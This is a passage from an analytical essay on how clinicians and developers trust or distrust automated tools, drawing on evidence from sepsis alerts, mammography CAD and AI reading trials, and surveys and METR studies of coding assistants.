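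The earlier failures still made the new alert less sensitive. With them in mind, Intermountain chose a higher threshold to avoid alert fatigue. The lower threshold in the table would have caught 31 more patients over the 15 months, but it would also have raised about 2,400 more false alarms, or roughly 80 for each extra patient. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, staff would spend about 13 hours finding one more person with a condition that often kills. Many hospitals would accept that, provided their staff kept answering the alarms.

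### What clinicians said about TREWS

Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed a sepsis alert called the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS. At one hospital, it replaced a rule-based alert that popped up whenever a patient met a fixed set of criteria. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses there after TREWS had been running for at least six months. All 20 preferred it to the old alert, which they described as repetitive and often wrong. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it kept telling him to reorder a test, even for patients he had already said did not have sepsis.

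The interviews contain little evidence that the old alert had damaged the new one's reputation. However, the researchers interviewed only regular users who had agreed to take part, so they probably missed clinicians who had given up on sepsis alerts altogether. One of the researchers works for Bayesian Health, the company behind TREWS.

Few interviewees understood how TREWS differed from its predecessor, and some thought it too only checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits. The interviewees had come to trust it because they had watched how it behaved with different patients, and because colleagues recommended it or they had read about its testing. The developers attended staff meetings, answered questions and adjusted the system in response to complaints.

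One of those adjustments resembles Intermountain's delay. TREWS sent an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, so that a doctor who went to the bedside would find something to confirm it. But an alert is most valuable before the signs are obvious, when a doctor has the least reason to believe it. Clinicians who were asked what would persuade them to act that early suggested evidence from a clinical trial, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later learning that the patient had sepsis.

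Clinicians elsewhere also seem to separate a bad alert from alerts in general. Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues (2022), in *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, interviewed 15 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania, which had already tried two versions of a sepsis warning. The clinicians remembered such alerts as frequent and inaccurate, and one said she dismissed them just to clear the screen. But they still wanted an alert they could trust, with a clear next step. It is easier to welcome a hypothetical alert than a real one during a shift, so the interviews show openness to a replacement rather than willingness to use it.

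### How doctors used the TREWS alerts

In a larger study, doctors did use TREWS. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) examined 469,419 patient visits at five hospitals over two years. TREWS flagged 31,591 of them, including 82 per cent of those with sepsis. Doctors or other clinicians with similar responsibilities recorded a judgment of the alert for 89 per cent of flagged patients. Users of comparable systems typically respond to 6 to 45 per cent of alerts.

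Clinicians were also selective. Based on the figures, they confirmed about 71 per cent of the alerts they judged when the patient had sepsis, and about 25 per cent when the patient did not. If they had simply distrusted or obeyed the alerts, they would have confirmed about the same share in both groups. Defenders of distrust recommend this kind of use, in which people check the alerts they receive. The figures may slightly overstate how selective the clinicians were, because the researchers identified sepsis from the records afterwards, and a doctor's decision to treat a patient may have influenced the label.

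Whether staff responded to an alert depended more on who received it than on which patient it concerned. Emergency department staff were about 22 per cent more likely than others to judge an alert within three hours, and so were people who had recently used the system. Clinicians were less likely to respond after many alerts in the previous 24 hours. Recent users may have responded more because they had seen the alerts prove correct, or they may respond to every alert.

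Wariness probably did the most harm when patients didn't look septic, because doctors are unlikely to think of sepsis in those patients without an alert. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct alert if the patient was younger, lacked key symptoms or was severely ill in other ways. They also dismissed more correct alerts in the evening and at night.

In a companion study published in 2022, Adams, Henry and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were 3.3 percentage points less likely to die in hospital than the rest, after adjustment for differences between the groups (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7 per cent.

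The alerts that doctors confirmed were not a random sample. Doctors confirm an alert quickly when the case is clear, and they treat clear cases quickly anyway. Patients with confusing symptoms or several other illnesses are more likely to be in the comparison group and more likely to die. The researchers adjusted for differences found in the records, but doctors at the bedside also see things that are not recorded.

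The size of the difference in deaths is another reason for caution. Patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly had antibiotics ordered 1.85 hours earlier. If each hour of delay raises mortality by 4 per cent, the estimate used earlier for Epic's model, that would reduce deaths by about 7 per cent, well under half the difference Adams and colleagues found. Either prompt confirmation also helps in other ways, or much of the difference existed before anyone confirmed an alert.

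The US Food and Drug Administration cleared TREWS in 2026, but clearance doesn't show whether it saves lives. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites a finding that 96.4 per cent of American AI medical devices were cleared without clinical trial evidence.

### From 13 per cent to over 90 at Yale

The largest change in use was at Yale New Haven Health. Jennifer Johnson, a critical care nurse practitioner there, presented the figures at a webinar, and AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024) reports them. AgileMD sells eCART, the system Yale switched to.

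In the first ten months of 2023, Epic's sepsis model produced more than 140,000 alerts at Yale, about 460 a day, and staff acknowledged 13 per cent of them. After Yale switched to eCART, nurses screened for sepsis, assessed how worried they were about the patient, or did both, for over 90 per cent of patients with a raised score. Johnson said this was the first time in more than ten years that Yale had achieved universal adoption of a tool of this kind.

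The first figure is a share of alerts, and the second is a share of patients. If each patient had set off eight Epic alerts and staff had acknowledged one alert per patient, they would have acknowledged 13 per cent of alerts but responded to every patient. The improvement could therefore be much smaller than it looks, though nurses would still have good reason to complain about dismissing seven useless alerts for each one they answered.

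eCART looks for patients who are deteriorating for any reason, and about 40 per cent of those it flags have sepsis. Yale also changed what staff do after an alert. A raised score opens a set of steps in the patient's record, such as measuring vital signs more often, and managers track whether nurses complete them. Nurses can complete the required steps without trusting the score or, like some of the Berlin operators, without taking in what they read.

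Mirugwe also compares Yale's 13 per cent with the results of TREWS. He attributes the low figure as much to alert fatigue and workload as to Epic's model, and warns against attributing the difference between the two systems to a single cause. He still thinks clinicians' involvement in designing TREWS was a major reason for its success. That is plausible, and Intermountain's experience suggests the same, but no hospital has tested it by introducing the same alert with and without clinicians' involvement. Hospitals whose second alert also failed are less likely to publish what happened.

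### What ignoring a useful alert costs

If TREWS does lower mortality, its results give a rough estimate of the harm from ignoring its alerts. About one flagged patient in eight had sepsis, had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within the next day. These are the patients a prompt response could help. If confirming the alert lowers their risk of death by 3.3 percentage points, ignoring about 250 alerts leads to one additional death. If the only benefit is that antibiotics come 1.85 hours earlier, ignoring about 700 alerts leads to one additional death.

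At ten minutes per alert, staff would therefore spend between 40 and 120 hours to save a life. A similar estimate for Epic's first version was about 580 hours. A nurse who learned to ignore that version and now ignores a better one is making a mistake that loses perhaps five to fourteen times as many lives per hour of work avoided.

But these figures depend on the assumption that earlier treatment caused the lower mortality. A randomized trial can test that by showing alerts on some wards and hiding them on others, since hiding an alert has the same effect on a patient as everybody ignoring it. The largest such trial, SCREEN, ran in five Saudi Arabian hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021, and Critical Care Reviews describes it in detail.

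SCREEN randomly assigned 45 wards to nine groups, which switched from hidden to visible alerts one after another. The researchers analyzed 60,055 patients on 43 of the wards. The software used a simple rule that triggered an alert if a patient had at least two of three danger signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

After adjustment for the ward and the time period, patients on wards with visible alerts had a 15 per cent lower risk of dying in hospital within 90 days than patients on wards with hidden ones (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93), equivalent to one life saved for every 206 patients screened. The unadjusted death rates were nearly the same, at 3.2 per cent with visible alerts and 3.1 per cent with hidden ones. The adjustment mattered because the wards switched to visible alerts over time, so the patients with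 visible alerts came later in the pandemic. They were more than twice as likely to have COVID-19 on admission and more likely to have weakened immune systems.

*Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, an article in the medical newsletter Sensible Medicine, calls the benefit "minuscule" and cites a crude reduction in deaths of 0.1 percentage points, or one life per thousand patients. But crude mortality was slightly higher with the alerts. The adjusted effect, if real, is not minuscule either, since it would mean about 143 lives saved among the 29,442 patients on wards with visible alerts. The article's stronger objection is that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died a week later counted as a survivor.

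A better reason for doubt is that the alerts changed treatment too little to explain such a large effect. Only 4,299 of the patients on wards with visible alerts triggered one, so the alerts would have had to save one in 30 of them. Of these patients, 14.4 per cent received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8 per cent of those whose alerts were hidden, a difference of about 330 people. The share tested for lactate rose by four percentage points. Staff may have watched flagged patients more closely or treated them sooner in ways these figures don't measure, but part of the adjusted difference probably reflects other changes during the pandemic.

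Responding to alerts also did some harm. Patients on wards with visible alerts were more likely to start dialysis or to catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on. Emergency calls for resuscitation were also more common, though fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure. Any estimate of lives lost by ignoring alerts should therefore subtract the harm that patients avoided by not being treated.

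SCREEN also shows that a hospital can get staff to respond to a crude alert. On the wards with visible alerts, nurses acknowledged alerts for 73 per cent of flagged patients and physicians for 72 per cent. The hospitals supported the alerts with training and monitoring. High rates of acknowledgment at Yale or Johns Hopkins therefore don't prove that clinicians recognized a better model.

Earlier randomized trials do not settle whether sepsis alerts reduce deaths. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) combined seven of them, with 3,409 septic patients, and found an odds ratio for death of 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.18). That is close to SCREEN's adjusted result, but the interval runs from a 40 per cent reduction in the odds of death to an 18 per cent increase. In the four trials that reported time to antibiotics,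 patients with an alert got them only about five minutes sooner on average. Most of the alerts in these trials may have been too weak, or too widely ignored, to make much difference. Ein Alshaeba and colleagues conclude that the evidence is insufficient to recommend screening, but their search ended in June 2024, before SCREEN was published.

So it is unclear how much ignoring even a fairly accurate alert harms patients, and for some alerts the harm may be close to zero. A clinician can reasonably doubt that a new alert will help her patients, whatever her experience with the old one.

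### Sending the alert straight to a rapid response team

A hospital can also prevent a doubtful nurse or doctor on the ward from blocking a warning. Many hospitals have a rapid response team of critical care staff who come to the bedside when a patient gets worse. Someone on the ward usually has to call the team, but at RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, software now notifies it directly.

The system uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a score for general decline that Epic's software recalculates every 15 minutes. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that a score above 60 sends a message to the rapid response team's phones. The software holds back the message if the patient is already in intensive care, is receiving only comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. According to Becker's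 Hospital Review, the message also gives the main reason for the alert. Becker's quotes one of the system's executives, who credits the alert's success to advice from front-line clinicians.

Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports results for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. After the system went live, mortality fell from 23.1 to 18.6 per cent, and the share of high-risk stays in which the team was activated rose from 25.3 to 37.5 per cent. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

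The study compared patients before and after the change, so it can't prove that the notifications reduced deaths, though Pennic writes that it did. The odds of death fell by 24 per cent in the crude figures but by 18 per cent after adjustment for patients' risk, so the later patients were less ill to begin with. Even the adjusted figure would mean that the team saved about one life for every four extra activations, which seems implausible. The hospitals also trained their staff and made them more alert to patients in decline, and the researchers credit the combination.

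Two studies with stronger designs also suggest that general warning systems can help. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) compared patients whose Deterioration Index was just above the alert threshold with similar patients just below it, and found that fewer of the patients above it needed their care escalated. NEJM Journal Watch describes a randomized trial of a different system, which looks for signs of trouble in nurses' notes and measurements. In 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, 0.55 per cent of patients died in hospital with the system and 0.95 per cent without it.

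RWJBarnabas got its results with the Deterioration Index, a score that Yale had rejected. In Yale's comparison of six early warning scores on more than 360,000 patients, the index was among the worst, and eCART would have produced nearly 48,000 fewer alerts. If the notifications did save lives, a mediocre score sent to people whose job is to respond may be more useful than a better one sent to people who have stopped looking at alerts.

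People still decide whether to act on an automatic notification. The team was not activated in more than 60 per cent of high-risk stays, and its members can grow tired of false alarms. But they are better placed than a ward nurse to find out whether an alert has improved, because they see more alerts and learn at the bedside which ones were right. A team that gets ten alerts a day sees 70 in a week, while a nurse who gets three a week would take about five months to see that many.

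## Mammography: from computer-aided detection to AI reading

In the 2000s, most American clinics began using software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), and large studies found that it didn't help. After years with that software, radiologists have had to judge AI programs that do a similar job by a different method. An ideal learner gives less weight to the record of a tool's older version, but these programs aren't new versions of the old software, so it is less clear that the old software's record should count at all.

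### Marks on the image

The older technology, computer-aided detection (CAD), searched a mammogram for patterns associated with cancer, mainly masses and specks of calcium, and marked them. A radiologist was supposed to read the image first without the marks, then review the marks and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first commercial system in 1998, after promising results on selected sets of mammograms.

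Routine screening is a harder test because very few of the women screened have cancer. CAD systems produced one to two false marks per case on average, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*. If CAD helped radiologists find a fifth more cancers, an optimistic assumption, that would be about one more for every 1,000 women. A radiologist who read 2,000 mammograms a year would then find about two more cancers with CAD and see 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

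Radiologists could also lose confidence in CAD because it marked too little. Nishikawa, a CAD researcher, told Radiology Today that designers want the program to mark only cancers. But a radiologist who notices an odd but harmless feature that the program left unmarked may conclude that it misses cancers too. He added that radiologists who don't take the marks seriously will get little benefit from them.

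In 2001 radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) for fewer than 5 per cent of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74 per cent of mammograms, as *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports.

### Two large studies of CAD

In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published an analysis of 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics in three states. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* reports that the analysis covered more than 222,000 women, 2,351 of them with breast cancer. Seven of the clinics adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. Afterwards they recalled 13.2 per cent of women, up from 10.1 per cent, and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. The cancer detection rate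 hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000.

The study was better at measuring false alarms than missed cancers, because only 156 women with cancer had their mammograms read at clinics using CAD. Sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 per cent, an increase that could have been due to chance or a real benefit. Fenton's team estimated that finding one additional cancer with CAD would take about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies.

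A larger study led by Constance Lehman followed in 2015. It covered 625,625 digital mammograms over seven years and found no improvement with CAD on any measure, according to The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*. The mammograms came from 323,973 women, and radiologists read 495,818 of them with CAD and 129,807 without. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Sensitivity was 85.3 per cent with CAD and 87.3 per cent without. The results were the same when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with CAD, so inexperience doesn't explain them.

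CAD may even have caused radiologists to miss cancers. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without it, sensitivity was 83.3 per cent with CAD and 89.6 per cent without. Lehman and her colleagues urge caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. But it fits an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible growth abnormal if the software hadn't marked it.

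Unlike Fenton's team, Lehman's found no increase in false alarms. The software may have improved, or radiologists may have learned to dismiss its marks. If they had, their wariness spared women needless recalls, but they still took an unmarked image as reassurance. The Berlin operators likewise didn't check an aid's diagnoses more carefully after seeing it miss faults. However, Fenton's team saw no sign that the effect of CAD faded with experience, although the clinics had used it for only 18 months on average.

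### Low trust and continued use

Clinics kept using CAD after the 2007 study. By 2012, radiologists in the network of clinics that supplied the data for both studies used it to read 83 per cent of screening mammograms. Medicare paid about $7 per examination for CAD and many private insurers paid more than $20, which came to over $400 million a year. In a commentary published alongside Lehman's study, Fenton called for Medicare to stop paying for it.

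Radiologists were lukewarm about CAD. In a survey reported in *Radiologists' perceptions of computer-aided detection versus double reading*, most viewed it at least somewhat favorably. They preferred having a second clinician read the images, but fewer of them did this in their own practice than used CAD.

High use is therefore weak evidence of trust. A clinic could buy the software and collect the payment while its radiologists dismissed nearly every mark, and those mammograms would still appear in the statistics as read with CAD. Individual radiologists may have abandoned the tool, in the sense used earlier, even if no one switched it off.

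### What AI reading changes

Engineers chose most of the features that older CAD programs looked for, such as the shape of a mass. Current programs are neural networks trained on large numbers of mammograms to recognize patterns associated with cancer. The developers of one system trained, validated and tested it on more than 200,000 scans, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

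A program of this kind can highlight suspicious areas, as CAD did, but it can also score the whole examination. The score matters most in Europe, where guidelines call for two radiologists to read every mammogram independently. A clinic can use it to decide which women need two human readers, or let the program replace one of the two readers. The idea of replacing a reader predates current AI. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012) reviewed research on whether one radiologist with CAD could match two without it.

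A newer method doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a comparison in which radiologists recalled 7.2 per cent of women with standard digital mammograms. AI would have recalled 14 per cent at one threshold and 41.8 per cent at a lower one. When the AI cleared a woman, it was right about 99.8 per cent of the time, roughly as often as the radiologists. That figure is high partly because few screened women have cancer. If five women in 1,000 have it, a program that cleared everybody would be right 99.5 per cent of the time.

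### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence for AI reading comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the program sorted mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two and highlighted suspicious findings. AI support increased the number of cancers detected by 29 per cent and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. This implies that only about one mammogram in eight got a second reading.

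The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This showed, as the trial was designed to test, that AI was not more than 20 per cent worse, but not that AI prevents interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* therefore overstates the result by saying that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

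The table compares MASAI with the two CAD studies. The number of cancers found in MASAI follows from its sensitivity and interval cancer rates.

| Study | Cancers found per 1,000 screened, without and with the software | False alarms per 1,000 women without cancer, without and with the software |
|---|---|---|
| CAD, seven American clinics, 1998–2002 | 4.15 and 4.20 | 98 and 128 |
| CAD, American clinics, 2003–2009 | 4.1 and 4.1 | 86 and 84 |
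| AI, MASAI, 2021–2022 | 5.0 and 6.4 | 15 and 15 |

In MASAI, screening sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. That corresponds to about 338 cancers found at screening in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76. Yet the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 women would otherwise have received a diagnosis within two years, the drop in interval cancers should have been much larger.

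Chance may account for part of the mismatch. Many of the extra cancers probably grew slowly enough that the next screening would have caught them, and some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. These slow-growing cancers also make the gain in sensitivity look larger, because a cancer that nobody finds within two years doesn't count as missed. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were large or advanced (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively. It will take longer to learn whether AI reading prevents deaths.

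Unlike the early studies of CAD, MASAI tested radiologists and software working together in ordinary screening. Its results may not carry over to the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate. American radiologists also raise several times as many false alarms as Swedish ones.

### Newer trials

A much larger British trial, EDITH, is testing whether AI can replace the second reader. It is to include 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026). In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the start of recruitment but warns that the tool won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

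Another trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI to choose women for an additional MRI scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that among women whose mammograms looked normal but whom AI had classified as high risk, the rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as high in those who had the MRI as in those who didn't. Because both groups had been classified as high risk and only one had the scan, much of the benefit may come from MRI itself. AI's contribution was to select women who were likely to gain from it.

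### Whether radiologists hold CAD against AI

There is little direct evidence that experience with CAD shapes what radiologists think of AI. *Radiologist preferences for artificial intelligence-based decision support during screening mammography interpretation* (2022) combined interviews with an experiment in which radiologists chose between hypothetical tools. Most were likely to say they intended to adopt AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch*. The researchers suggested that experience with CAD may affect radiologists' attitudes, but the study did not show this.

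*AI in breast screening mammography* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 87 British screen readers, about a tenth of the country's total. In the survey, 63 per cent had a positive view of AI in screening, but most considered national guidelines and independent prospective studies essential before they would use it, and they gave little weight to evidence from vendors. One predicted that AI would "increase recall rates" and leave radiologists to deal with the consequences. CAD had increased recall rates in Fenton's seven clinics, though the respondent didn't mention CAD.

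In Sweden, 38 of the 47 breast radiologists surveyed for *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening* were positive or somewhat positive about AI. Those who struggled to find time for screen reading tended to be more positive, so workload may matter more than the history of CAD. In *Radiologists' Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, Goh, Ng and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists in Singapore were most confident in systems tested on local patients. To isolate the effect of CAD on attitudes to AI, a survey would have to compare radiologists who had used CAD with others of similar age and training who hadn't.

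Some experts explicitly cite the earlier technology. Joann Elmore, who had worked on the 2007 CAD study, co-wrote an editorial urging doctors to be cautious with AI because similar advances had led to more false positives and overtreatment (reported in Imaging Technology News, 2022).

Radiologists have also distrusted AI in practice. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that in a trial with nearly 55,000 women, radiologists were up to three times as likely to trust a human's opinion as the AI's, even though the AI detected more cancers. These figures do not link that preference to CAD. To judge whether the preference was a mistake, we would need to know how many women later turned out to have cancer after radiologists overruled the AI's warnings. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, Lars Grimm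 expects longer follow-up to show how many cancers the trial missed.

Memories of CAD haven't kept AI out of American radiologists' clinics. About 47 per cent of 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging said they had implemented AI for detecting breast cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*. The researchers concluded that the tools need more refinement and validation to have a meaningful effect. For these practices, repeating the experience with CAD may be a greater risk than disuse.

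### From one algorithm to another

Experiments with the public give reason to expect some distrust to spread from one algorithm to another. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one, people read that either an algorithm or a person had cut a disabled Arkansas woman's weekly home care from 56 hours to 32. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or person was to make mistakes in the same job in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. People who worked in technology showed a similar gap, and scores on a test of AI knowledge didn't predict who would generalize more.

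Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to a belief that algorithms are more alike than people are. When they told participants that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, which had very little in common, the average rating fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. In another study, the rating fell from 5.39 to 4.30 if a person would make the final decision.

That reassurance would have been misplaced in mammography, where radiologists always made the final decision with CAD but found no more cancers with it than without it.

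In the main studies, everyone read about a failure before giving a rating, so some of the gap may reflect what people already thought of algorithms. It can also be reasonable to generalize more from algorithms than from people, because two programs for the same task may share a supplier, training data or a design flaw, whereas one clerk's carelessness is weak evidence of another's. A radiologist who has examined thousands of CAD marks also knows far more about what went wrong than the participants, who had read a short news story about government services.

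### Whether the wait was justified

CAD programs work differently from neural networks, so their record is weak evidence of how well a neural network recognizes cancer or what errors it will make. But CAD's record is a reason to be cautious about early results. On selected sets of mammograms with many cancers, CAD programs had higher sensitivity than radiologists, yet they brought no clear benefit in routine practice.

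Much of the early research on AI had the same weakness. De Vries and colleagues cite a review of 23 studies from 2010 to 2018, most of them small and retrospective, with an unusually high share of cancers and no test in real screening. Radiologists who remembered CAD had good reason to wait for trials, but their doubt should fade once a good trial has results. In a Swedish clinic with two readers per mammogram, CAD's failure is no longer a good argument against the system tested in the MASAI trial, though doubts about the value of finding more cancers remain.

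If equally good AI had been available earlier, waiting to use it had a downside. For each million women screened, MASAI's results imply about 1,400 more cancers found at screening. They also imply about 210 fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from roughly 620 fewer to 320 more. AI would also have saved about 880,000 readings, which is the minimum annual work of 176 British screen readers, who must each read at least 5,000 mammograms a year.

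In American clinics that adopted CAD without waiting, the harm was extra recalls and biopsies. The change in Fenton's seven clinics amounts to 31,000 more recalls and 2,900 more biopsies per million mammograms, with perhaps 50 more cancers found. Insurers were still paying for CAD in 2015, 13 years after Medicare raised its payment.

Nobody knows how many women the wait for AI harmed, because earlier programs may have been worse than the one in MASAI and it is unclear how many of the additional cancers would have been fatal. It is also unclear whether memories of CAD caused the delay. Health services would probably have wanted trials of any software that took over part of a radiologist's work. MASAI enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, and researchers then had to wait two years for interval cancers to appear. If clinics everywhere had adopted AI first, researchers would have struggled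 to find a comparison group and might have had to estimate its effects from clinic records years later, as they did with CAD.

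## Software developers and coding assistants

In American radiology, about 20 years passed between the approval of the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system and good trials of its successor. Programmers get a noticeably better tool every few months, so an accurate opinion of these tools may be wrong six months later. A coding assistant is a language model that suggests code or answers questions about it. A coding agent also edits files, runs commands and tests the results, often for long stretches without human intervention.

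### A survey that changed its question

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using AI tools rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 62 per cent in 2024 and 79 per cent in 2025. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43 per cent in 2024 to 33 per cent in 2025. In the site's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 46 per cent actively distrusted the tools' accuracy. Two-thirds complained of solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45 per cent found debugging AI-generated code more time-consuming.

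Part of the fall in trust may be due to the neutral answer Stack Overflow added to its questionnaire in 2025, which drew some people away from the other answers. But it can't explain why the share with a negative view of AI tools tripled over the same year, from 6.4 to 20.4 per cent.

That decline in opinion has since stopped. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 62 per cent viewed AI tools favorably and 21.5 per cent unfavorably, both slightly more than the year before. Use has probably kept rising. The share using agents rose from 31 per cent in the 2025 survey to 59 per cent in a smaller one in April 2026. The 2026 survey worded its questions about AI use differently, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains, so its usage figures aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

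The trust question changed much more. In 2025 developers rated how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output. In 2026 they chose among these answers:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
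| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

We can't tell from Stack Overflow's 2026 survey whether developers' trust in AI tools has risen or fallen since 2025, because the question changed. In 2025 respondents said how much they trusted the tools' accuracy, while most of the 2026 answers describe conditions for relying on the tools. Stack Overflow counts everyone who expressed any trust in 2026, 87 per cent, and calls this a huge increase from 31 per cent the year before. But a programmer who reads every line because she thinks the tool is often wrong could have answered "highly distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing her mind.

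The new question is more useful for another purpose, because its most popular answer comes close to describing checked use. Only one developer in eight rejects AI for most work, and only one in fifteen would trust it with important decisions. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67 per cent of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know, but only 20 per cent use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot software in production, the version that real customers depend on. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) likewise says that code must pass manual checks before release.

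Frequent users are also less likely to say that distrust holds them back. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47 per cent of weekly users gave lack of trust as a barrier to learning with AI, against 38 per cent of daily users. Either regular use reassures people or those who were already confident use AI more. None of these samples is random. Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own site, which many developers now visit less because they ask an AI instead, so its surveys may miss some of the heaviest users.

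### Slower, but feeling faster

In July 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Anthropic's early-2025 models.

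The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. It had actually increased their working time by 19 per cent.

The developers were selective, accepting fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, but they lost time reading, testing and discarding the rest. Someone who had given up AI for this kind of work in early 2025 would have finished sooner. The result also gives reason to doubt judgments of a tool based on experience, because these developers had just done the work and still believed that AI had sped them up.

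METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers who returned from the first took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent less, though for both groups the data were compatible with no effect. METR considered these estimates unreliable because many developers had declined to take part, or had held back tasks, to avoid working without AI. If the missing tasks were the ones where AI helps most, the true saving was larger. But refusing to work without a tool doesn't prove that it saves time, since developers in the first experiment also felt faster than they were. METR has since tried to estimate time savings from transcripts of coding agents' work, a project listed in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

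### How quickly a verdict goes out of date

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR times skilled people on various tasks, mostly in software, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. It measures how hard a task the model can do, and the model may need much less than ten hours for a task that takes people ten hours.

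In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, a verdict formed a year ago predates about a tenfold rise in horizons, and one formed six months ago predates about a threefold rise. The increase from about one hour to 27 over 20 months implies a slower pace of about sevenfold a year, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

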